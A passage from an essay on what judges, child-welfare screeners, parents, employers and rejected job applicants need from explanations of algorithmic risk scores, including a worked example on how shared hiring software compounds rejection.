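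The judge also needs to know how accurate the score has been in past cases, which no explanation shows. The eight judges in the Public Safety Assessment study ignored lists of changes that would have altered the score. Such lists would matter more to a prisoner preparing for a parole hearing, who can still take a course or earn a diploma. Babic and Cohen's presumption in favour of interpretable models seems right for courts, especially because simple formulas have predicted reoffending about as well as complex ones.

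### What a social worker needs

A call screener most needs to catch errors in the case they are handling. A short, accurate list of what raised the family's score, like the one a screener in Allegheny County asked for, would help with that far more than a general explanation of the formula.

The experiments are a reason to test such a list before adopting it, since it might make screeners more likely to accept wrong scores. A county could show the list for a randomly chosen half of reports and compare what happens to the children, much as the Colorado trial did with the score itself. It should also check whether screeners who see the list still notice scores based on faulty data.

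The parents need an explanation because they may want to correct a record or answer a suspicion, and few could do this alone. Vredenburgh argues that caseworkers can explain an institution's decisions and help people challenge them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask what was missing. In Allegheny County, investigators don't see the score, so the parents would need access to someone who does.

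### What an employer needs

An employer can evaluate a hiring model mostly from records and test applications, so it needs an explanation of each result less than a judge or a screener does. A written reason for each ranking could even be worse than none if it reassured recruiters but left out the influence of an applicant's name or college.

Rejected job applicants need explanations, but Vredenburgh thinks employers owe them less than lenders owe people who are refused credit. A single job rejection usually does less harm than a refusal of credit, so employers may only need to justify their methods when statistics suggest discrimination. American law works this way. Vredenburgh also observes that personalised explanations matter less when institutions use different criteria, because someone who does badly under one set may do well under another.

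Shared software can remove that protection. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the screening at each of 20 employers. If the employers all use independent criteria, the applicant's chance of failing everywhere is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1 per cent. If they all use the same score and the same cutoff, it is 70 per cent. Real employers fall between these extremes, since they can set up the same product differently. But the closer they come to using a single score, the more a low score resembles a refusal of credit, and the stronger the applicant's claim to an explanation.
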